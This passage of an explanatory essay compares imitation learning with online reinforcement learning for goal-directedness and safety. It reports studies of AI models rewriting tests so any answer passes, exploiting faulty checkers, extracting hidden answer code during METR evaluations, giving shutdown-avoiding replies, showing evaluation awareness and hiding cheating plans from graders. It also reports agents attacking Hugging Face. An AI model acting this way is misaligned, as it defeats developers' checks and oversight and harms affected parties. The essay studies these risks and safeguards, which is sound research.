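- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. The online advantage shrank to about 1 point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular reference summary. A perfect checker would have to know the reference, and could then simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

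The explanation predicts both results, but neither rules out alternatives. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help. The explanation also predicts that the online method's advantage should disappear with unlimited preference data, which would eventually include examples of how to write every part of a good summary. The online method's steady lead in the experiments suggests that the available dataset was far too small to test this.

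On this account, the advantage comes mainly from the form in which the model learns the preferences. Once the reward model exists, a powerful enough computer could work out the best policy without sampling from the current one, so on-policy attempts are just a practical way of searching for it. The argument is different for the bug-fixing assistant, because the company can already check fixes with the program's tests and doesn't have to train a checker from examples.

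## How strongly a model trained on logged data pursues a goal

Most people whose behaviour is logged are trying to achieve something. In his comment on gwern's post, Schulman thought that a model trained to predict their behaviour would therefore be somewhat goal-directed, though less so than a model trained by reinforcement learning. The difference depends a good deal on whose behaviour is logged and how the developer uses the model.

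### Why a clone may pursue goals weakly

The behaviour cloning loss has no term for outcomes, so a perfect clone repeats its experts' mistakes as often as they made them. As a clone gets better at prediction, it reproduces these mistakes more accurately instead of learning to avoid them.

The programmers also had different goals. Some were trying to fix the fault permanently, while others were trying to close the ticket quickly. A model trained to imitate all of them therefore doesn't pursue any single goal consistently across many sessions.

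The clone averages less within a single session, because it can read what it has already done and continue in the style of one kind of programmer. Suppose 30 per cent of the logs come from careful programmers, who run the tests after 95 per cent of their edits, and the rest come from hurried ones, who run them after 20 per cent. The probability that the clone runs the tests after its first edit is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2, or about 43 per cent. If it runs them, the session looks more like a careful programmer's, and the probability of a test after the second edit rises to 70 per cent. After two tests in a row, it is 88 per cent. The clone therefore works carefully in about three sessions out of ten and hurriedly in the rest.

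A developer can remove some copied mistakes by making the clone always take its most likely action. In the booking example, this eliminates the surcharge, which only a tenth of the programmers chose. But it helps only where the most common choice is good. In the five-strategy example, the most common strategy is poor, and always using it would lower the success rate from 41 to 20 per cent.

### Predicting someone who has a purpose

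These arguments are much weaker if the logs come from one skilled person with one aim. To predict what an expert programmer will do in an unfamiliar program, a model has to work out roughly what the programmer would, such as where the fault is and which change would remove it, rather than repeat edits it has seen before. A model that does this reliably in new situations will behave very much like someone trying to fix the bug.

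The clone still copies its persistence from the expert, though. If the expert gives up on hard bugs after an hour, an accurate clone does too, even if it could have found the fault in another ten minutes. Its goal pursuit is then weak, because it fails to use an ability it has. On this argument, a clone pursues goals about as strongly as the experts did, and extra ability doesn't make it pursue them more strongly.

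### Asking for a high score

Return-conditioned imitation, the method behind the Decision Transformer, is meant to get better performance from the same logs by conditioning the model on a high score. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) explain in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* that it can learn even from bad sessions because any attempt, however poor, is a perfect demonstration of how to get the score it got.

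When scores are pass or fail, asking for a pass multiplies the probability of each strategy by its success rate and rescales the results to sum to one. In the five-strategy example, this would raise the clone's success rate from 41 to 62 per cent, well short of the 90 per cent that its two best strategies achieve.

The method can also favour actions that succeeded by luck. Suppose a small repair always saves the company one hour, while rewriting the whole program saves ten hours one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. Every session labelled "ten hours" is then a rewrite, so a model asked to save ten hours will rewrite the program every time and save half an hour on average.

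The model can also be too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player chooses later, and every other sequence loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to choose two more, so most of the winners started with a heart.

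A perfect imitator of the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. This is a mistake, because the imitator would win every game it started with a diamond. All the winning games in its data that start with a diamond continue with two more diamonds, so the imitator would continue that way too. Its first choice reflects how the random players would have continued, rather than how well it would continue itself.

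Training the imitator on its own winning games corrects this. It always wins when it starts with a diamond and wins half the time when it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond start, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy, as long as the first policy gives every action some probability in every situation. This is a simple form of online reinforcement learning, because the current policy produces the games and the reward determines which ones it is trained to imitate.

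They also tested this on noughts and crosses. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, had it play against an opponent that moved at random while asking it to win, and then trained it further on those games. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Average score | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first, asked to win | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Moving first, no request | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
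| Moving second, asked to win | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Moving second, no request | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

After two rounds of retraining, when the model moved first, it did better without being asked to win than it originally had when asked. Retraining had made winning more of a default. This did not carry over to games in which the model moved second, probably because it moved first in all the new training games.

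### Joining parts of different logs

An imitator has particular trouble when no single log shows the whole solution. Suppose one recorded route through a maze starts at A, another ends at D, and the two cross at E. Together they contain a path from A to D, but no log shows that full path, so a model that imitates whole routes has no example to copy.

Offline reinforcement learning can find the route by estimating the value of each place, which is the reward still obtainable from there. Reaching D earns 1, so the places just before D on the second route also get a value of 1, and this value passes back along that route to E. E is also on the first route, so the value continues back along the first route to A. The policy then moves from each place to the neighbour with the highest value.

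Kumar and colleagues compared published results for imitation methods and offline reinforcement learning on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks. On the locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots learn to run or walk, imitation methods such as the Decision Transformer did about as well as offline reinforcement learning. On the harder maze tasks, imitation with score labels did far worse than offline reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the locomotion logs, which came from the training runs of online reinforcement learning agents and already contained complete, successful attempts. The imitation methods' success on those tasks therefore depended partly on exploration that other agents had done.

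A single round of improvement on the logged behaviour isn't enough to solve the mazes. It rates each move by assuming the agent will then behave as the recorded travellers did, so the correct turn can look bad if most of them got lost after taking it. This is the same error as avoiding the diamond in the card game.

Changing the label helps more. Imitators did well in the mazes when the label was a place to reach, because every recorded route shows how to reach each place along it, and a long journey can be split into shorter ones. But the developer has to know that the task can be split this way.

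Training on reward can outperform imitation even when the logs come from near-experts. In tests on seven Atari games, offline reinforcement learning beat behaviour cloning, but only after the researchers tuned it carefully. Replacing some of the expert data with noisier play improved its results further, apparently because the bad moves showed what to avoid. All of this used logged data, so a model can learn to pursue a score more effectively than the people in its logs without practising itself, provided its training method uses the score well.

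### Taking its own actions as evidence

The clone that ran the tests twice and then kept running them was, in effect, using its own actions as evidence about which kind of programmer it was imitating. This is harmless when the logs leave out only the programmer's habits, but it causes problems when they leave out something the programmer knew about the world.

Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem in 2021. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a stock trader who has private information. The trader buys when the price is about to rise and sells when it is about to fall, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model trained on these trades without the private information learns that buying and selling are equally common and that a profit always follows. When it trades by itself, it buys or sells at random and loses half the time, but it still predicts a profit after every trade.

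The bug-fixing assistant could make the same error. Suppose the programmers in the logs often learned from a phone call which file contained the fault, so their first edit was nearly always right. The assistant has to guess the file, but after editing it, closes the ticket as the programmers did. Even a model cloned from very determined experts would stop too early here, because none of them had needed to try a second file.

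More logs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the phone calls would be missing from those too. Ortega and colleagues proposed a solution that requires an expert who has the hidden information during training. Douglas and colleagues instead let the model act and trained it on the results.

One experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct position in every game, while the correct positions of the other five changed each time. The recorded players knew the full code and always opened the lock. The model could learn only the ten fixed positions, but after setting the other five it confidently predicted that the lock would open. Training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, reduced a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The correction was useful because an agent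 has to recognise a failure before it can try again, but the experiment does not show that the model pursued its goal any better afterwards.

### Measuring willingness apart from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the ratio

$$\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of abilities}-\text{random score}}$$

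The ratio is 1 for a model that fully uses its abilities, however limited, and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated towers show what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when estimating one block. If random towers average 15 cm, simulated ones 17.5 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm, the model gains 1.5 cm over random out of a possible 2.5 cm, so the ratio is 0.6.

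They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, on this task and three others. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. They also tried a prompt that encouraged one of the models to "really go for it". Its towers improved but were still well below what its measuring ability allowed.

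The ratio also ranked the models differently than their raw scores did. In a task with random disturbances, no model planned and built towers perfectly, but two still had very high ratios. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly but did no better than the others when it also had to choose the design, so its ratio was lower.

A low ratio could reflect poor planning, since combining subtasks may itself take ability. Everitt and colleagues looked through the logs and found that the models nearly always had a sensible plan, which makes this explanation less likely. Alternatively, developers may have trained the models to be quick or brief, in which case the models may have been pursuing a different goal from the one in the prompt.

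Mistaken beliefs can also be confused with weak goal pursuit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls. They also trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but mistaken about where things were.

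That figure is probably too high. In an open grid, up to two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer to the goal, so even an inaccurate map will often seem to justify a wrong move. In mazes, where fewer moves are right, the share fell to 37 per cent.

Some of the model's moves did not serve the goal. When Arghal and colleagues placed a key in a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model copied a habit from human players that interferes with the goal in the prompt.

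A model can also have the right information and still not act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in a grid with a locked door. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. They estimated where the model believed it was and how much it valued each position, then calculated how much value its chosen move gave up. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced the model to move at once and 0.268 when they let it reason first. These estimates are rough, because the values were inferred from the model's own choices and predicted only 45 per cent of new moves with reasoning and 29 per cent without it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

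*STOCKTAKE* (2026) makes a similar separation for longer tasks, in which an agent has to infer hidden events, such as a failing supplier, from noisy signs. It compares the agent with a calculated policy that receives the same observations. The paper separately measures how long the agent takes to detect a change and how often it acts on what it has detected.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

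AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning, and reached Grandmaster level by 2019. Reinforcement learning made it much harder to beat, but the practice also improved its skill, so its results don't show whether it was making fuller use of the skill it already had.

The new measurements could separate these two kinds of improvement, but so far researchers have mostly used them to study finished models. Everitt and colleagues did not compare training methods. They also left out reasoning models, whose developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Arghal and colleagues left other training methods to future work.

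Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, come closer to the comparison. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models sets of buttons with different average payoffs. The models explained the right approach 87 per cent of the time. But even when their explanation was correct, they chose the best button tried so far 64 per cent of the time and left many buttons untried. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap between their explanations and their choices. This is evidence that reward can strengthen goal pursuit in a model that has already learned by imitation.

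Schmied and colleagues also suspected that imitation causes a second fault. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to choose whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards. It did this 96 per cent of the time in their tests, compared with 14 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model. Cloned policies in other settings are known to copy their own previous actions in this way. But the larger model had also learned largely by prediction and mostly avoided the fault, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

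Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then RLVR. They gave it 76 scenarios and had another model judge whether each reply showed instrumental behaviour, meaning steps that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding a mistake.

| Stage | Replies judged instrumental |
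|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% |

Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, the model stopped giving such replies in 13 scenarios and started giving them in 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. The peak at step 200 is less certain, because it is the highest of many measurements and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the replies at that step.

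The fall is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily increases this sort of behaviour, but it doesn't show that goal pursuit became weaker. A model can work single-mindedly on a maths problem without producing plans to avoid shutdown, and RLVR does little to encourage such plans. The replies also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some off before they reached a plan if later versions of the model reasoned for longer. RLVR also started from a model that the earlier stages had already changed.

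None of these studies applies Everitt and colleagues' ratio to two copies of one base model, one trained by imitation and the other by online reinforcement learning. Without that comparison, a higher task score after reinforcement learning doesn't establish stronger goal pursuit. The comparison would be fairly simple to run with the tower task. If the copy trained by reinforcement learning built taller towers only because it had got better at measuring blocks, its ratio would stay the same, but the ratio would rise if the copy took more measurements before building while measuring no better in the separate task.

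## Whether imitation is the safer way to train

In the booking example, the clone copied the programmers' bad patches along with the good ones, while reinforcement learning favoured whatever passed the tests. The cloned assistant is therefore about as safe as the people it copies, while the safety of the reinforced one depends largely on how well its tests catch bad patches. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score in a way its developer didn't intend.

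Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether imitation is safer. Some think it is, because it keeps a model close to what people do and does not reward it for exploiting a faulty score. Others think online training is the main danger, because it lets a model search for faults in the score, and they consider training on a fixed dataset much less dangerous. Still others argue that any system capable of demanding work must pursue goals, however it was trained.

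### The case for imitation

The similarity between a clone and its experts limits how badly it can behave. Suppose the programmers rewrite the tests to hide a failure in a share a of their sessions. Let δ be the *total variation distance* between the clone's sessions and theirs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. The probability that the clone rewrites the tests is then at most

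$$a+\delta\le a+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions over whole sessions, and the inequality is a standard result known as Pinsker's. With a divergence of 0.02, δ is at most 0.1.

This is more reassuring about common faults than about rare disasters. If the programmers delete a customer's data in one session in 10,000, the limit still allows the clone to do so in about 10 per cent of sessions. But the cloning loss is lowest when the clone deletes data exactly as often as the programmers did, so it doesn't push the clone towards that limit.

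Reinforcement learning can push a model much further. Suppose the clone rewrites the tests in one attempt in 10,000, and that this always earns a reward of 1. On a bug that the assistant can't fix, every honest attempt earns 0. With a KL penalty of strength b = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of rewriting the tests by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the assistant does it 69 per cent of the time. On a bug that the assistant already fixes nine times in ten, honest repairs also earn 1 and their weight grows by the same factor, so the share of rewritten tests stays near one in 10,000. Reinforcement learning therefore increases hacking most on tasks that are too hard for the model. A language model uses the same parameters for every bug, so a habit learned on the hard ones can spread to the easy ones.

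One objection to the claim that imitation is safer is that people lie, manipulate and cheat, and their writing includes examples of this. A model that predicts this writing well can do the same in contexts where a person probably would. Developers can filter the data, but they can't always recognise deception in it.

A good predictor may also learn to do things that the people who wrote its training text could not. Suppose a file contains a hash followed by the password it was computed from. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a password but hard to turn back into one. Whoever made the file started from the password, but a model that reads from left to right has to predict the password from the hash. It can lower its loss by learning to break weak hashes, even if nobody in its training data ever did so.

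The expert may itself be a model trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled model, for example, imitates R1. A clone of such an expert would copy any reward hacks the expert had learned. A clone can also fail in situations that the logs don't cover, as the driving network ALVINN did when it left the road.

### When the model already knows a trick

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The two starting models, N20 and N40, were fine-tuned on different mixtures of examples. Each was then trained with GRPO against a checker that accepted some wrong answers.

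| Share of answers | N40, fine-tuned | N40, after GRPO | N20, fine-tuned | N20, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 98.8% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.0% | 97.2% | 49.3% | 98.3% |

The last row is the first row minus the second. This assumes that the checker accepted every correct answer, which is consistent with the paper's figures for hacking. The runs were very short, at 320 responses each. All five repetitions with N40 showed the same changes.

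Even before they received any reward, both models often gave wrong answers that passed the checker, so imitation had not prevented this. Reinforcement learning then made the problem much worse by replacing both correct and rejected answers with wrong ones that passed. Correct answers received the same reward as these wrong ones but were slightly less common at the start, and training tends to replace the less likely of two equally rewarded answers with the more likely one.

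That effect alone is too small to explain the result. If N40 were choosing among three outcomes, exact gradient training would raise the ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones from 1.3:1 to about 2.5:1 by the time rejections became as rare as they did. The actual ratio reached 44:1. Shared parameters probably explain much of the difference. A trick that gets wrong answers past the checker may work on many problems, so each success reinforces it on the others too, whereas each problem needs its own correct solution.

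The fine-tuned models serve as an imitation-trained baseline. A stricter control would have given another copy of each model the same amount of further fine-tuning. In theory, each copy's rate of hacking would have stayed close to the rate in its training examples, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that imitation can also affect which trick a model uses. Its models had to combine numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the solution file and the test file. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. It hacked about 60 per cent of the time, by changing the target to a number it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to hack only when supervised fine-tuning came first, but its hacking rate then rose to about 96 per cent, and it always hacked by rewriting the test so that any answer passed.

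Fine-tuning may have made this trick common enough for the larger model to find during reinforcement learning. If so, a developer can't judge the safety of an imitation stage only by how often the model misbehaves at the end of it. But the two models differ in size as well as training, so the gap between 60 and 96 per cent doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

### Searching for flaws

People who blame online training emphasise how many attempts it involves. Suppose the assistant finds a flaw in the scoring once in 100,000 attempts. A log of 1,000 sessions has about a 1 per cent chance of containing an example. An online run with 768 attempts per step, as in the factory puzzles, makes 768,000 attempts in 1,000 steps, so the assistant should find the flaw seven or eight times even if reinforcement never makes this more common. Each time exploiting the flaw succeeds, reinforcement makes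 the assistant more likely to do it again.

Offline reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit a flaw in the reward if somebody in the log has already exploited it. But many offline methods are designed to be pessimistic about actions that the log doesn't contain, which tends to keep the policy near the logged behaviour even when the reward is wrong. This pessimism also makes the policy less likely to find a good repair that nobody has tried, and finding such repairs may be why the company wanted to use reinforcement learning.

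*SimHack* (2026) draws on the largest set of runs on this question, with 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming exercises, 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million attempts. The results fit the idea that a model finds hacks by searching. Hacking began sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, as one would expect if it has to find a flaw first. A model's initial tendency to hack wasn't enough to predict when hacking would rise sharply, because the settings and chance also mattered. Giving the model easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse.

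*SimHack* also introduces a simulator that predicts the start of hacking without carrying out the full run, with a median error of 11.3 per cent. A developer could use these predictions to choose safer settings. But all 325 runs used reinforcement learning, so they can't show how an imitator would have behaved on the same exercises.

Reinforcement learning can also change a model when nobody has deliberately made its tasks hackable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that were first trained to have a particular character, based either on rules the developer assigned or on rules with the values behind them. These models rarely hacked programming tests at first, but learned to do so after reinforcement learning that rewarded it. The researchers then tried ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks they had not made hackable. On a separate test of reward hacking, the rate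 for the model with assigned rules rose from 23 to 30 per cent. On a test of lying, its rate rose from 18.6 to 25.2 per cent, and the other model's rose from 18.2 to 22.7 per cent.

Here too, the comparison is between a model before and after reinforcement learning. A copy trained on the same coding tasks by imitation might also have started to lie more, since any further training can weaken what a model learned earlier. Without such a copy for comparison, the increase in lying isn't evidence against reinforcement learning specifically.

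Some of the methods described earlier don't fit the offline view. A model trained with DPO, which is offline, can still drift towards deleting bookings. DAgger and on-policy distillation are online, but they have no task score to exploit. How much freedom the training signal leaves the assistant may be a better guide to the danger. A reward for passing the tests lets the assistant pass them by any means, while a teacher that scores every token leaves it much less freedom.

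The quality of the reward matters at least as much. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to stop reward hacking from leading to other misbehaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents alone caused some misbehaviour on only one evaluation, which concerned disrupting a monitor. After reinforcement learning on hackable tasks, the models became significantly more misaligned, and the change came as they learned to hack. Models that read the same documents but trained in an environment designed to resist hacking were less misaligned.

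This comparison keeps online reinforcement learning but removes the opportunity to hack, so it is good evidence that online training alone is not enough to produce the full effect. It has no group that learned the same hacks by copying demonstrations. However, the documents could do harm without any reward. *Shallow Beliefs* notes that in 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents linking hacking with misalignment, and had to dilute them to 1 per cent of the training text before they stopped affecting the model's initial behaviour.

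Reinforcement can also strengthen good behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, an OpenAI team rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being in realistic conversations. Devoting a small share of training to this improved the model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some for deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking. The reported comparison is with a model that lacked the extra training, so supervised fine-tuning on the same good conversations might have worked just as well.

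### Comparing models of equal capability

A clone that can't fix hard bugs will do less damage than a highly capable agent, but it is little use to a company that needs those bugs fixed. If gwern is right that systems that act will be more intelligent than systems that only predict, imitation may be safer partly because it produces weaker models. A fair comparison would then need models of equal capability.

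One argument is that capability requires goal pursuit, because a system can't rely on copying to get past an obstacle that nobody has met before. It needs some model of what its actions will lead to, and has to use that model to choose them. This is a kind of goal pursuit, whether the system acquired it by predicting people or by earning reward. On this view, an imitator that could do original research would be about as dangerous as a model trained by reinforcement learning that could do the same.

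But a system can pursue goals competently without having one fixed goal in every context. Suppose the company asks its assistant to repair the booking program, to write a test that exposes a fault in it, and to abandon a repair halfway through. A flexible assistant adopts the goal of each job and does all three. An assistant with a fixed goal of making tests pass does the repair equally well, but it has a reason to write a test that misses the fault and to keep working after it should have stopped. A system's capability is therefore a reason to expect it to pursue goals competently within a job, but not a reason to expect a single goal behind every job.

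Defenders of the argument reply that flexibility may not last. A research project needs some aims that persist for months, and a system with such aims has a reason to get rid of habits that interfere with them. Similarly, a person who refused free money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change. This pressure towards more consistent goals is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how strong it is. A system could also be excellent at research without devoting all its ability to a single outcome.

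The experiments give some support to both sides. Coding practice made models lie more in unrelated conversations, so training in one context can change behaviour in another. But the model with assigned rules still lied only about a quarter of the time on that test, and a tendency to lie isn't a goal. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, also believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. That is easier to explain if the context influences what the model pursues.

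Flexible goal pursuit can still be dangerous, because an assistant without a lifelong goal can do damage by trying too hard to finish its current task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Employees using the model saw failures that earlier evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had added new safeguards.

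Matching models by capability is also difficult when one of them cheats. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

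| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so someone looking for an equally capable imitator wouldn't know how capable it should be.

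METR didn't test an imitation-trained version of the model, so its results can't show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. Most inferences from recent incidents have the same problem. The blogger thezvi guesses that OpenAI's heavier use of reinforcement learning on long tasks has led to much more misalignment. That may be true, but the models are also smarter and work for longer, and either change could make misbehaviour more frequent.

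Distillation could provide a better comparison. A developer could train one model by reinforcement learning with a slightly flawed checker, then train another copy of the same base model to imitate only the first model's honest solutions. If the two reached the same score on carefully checked problems, any difference in cheating would be much easier to attribute to the training method. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

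### Safeguards for reinforcement learning

Developers who want the capability reinforcement learning brings can try to make the training safer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it looked for more evidence of alignment.

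OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

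In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in safety-critical industries. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

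Several of the proposals address flawed rewards and the search for them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists checks on training datasets, penalties for models that exploit their test environments, and repeated attempts by OpenAI's own models to break the sandboxes that contain them. If nobody responds to a priority alert, the training run pauses automatically. 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* adds that a colleague who did not help write the safety case must look for flaws in it, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run.

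By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and believed it should train frontier models without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A sandbox limits what a model can reach while it tries out behaviours, but it doesn't stop the model from learning to exploit a faulty score.

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only in tests, which makes evidence of its good behaviour less useful. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking it during training and setting levels at which a run can't proceed. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's methods, reports more awareness in newer and more advanced models on every evaluation shown. Those models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, and the comparison includes no imitation-trained control.

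The guidelines also advise hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that determine its reward. If a grader penalises a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. OpenAI accidentally broke this rule while training several recent models, and found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

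METR takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection.
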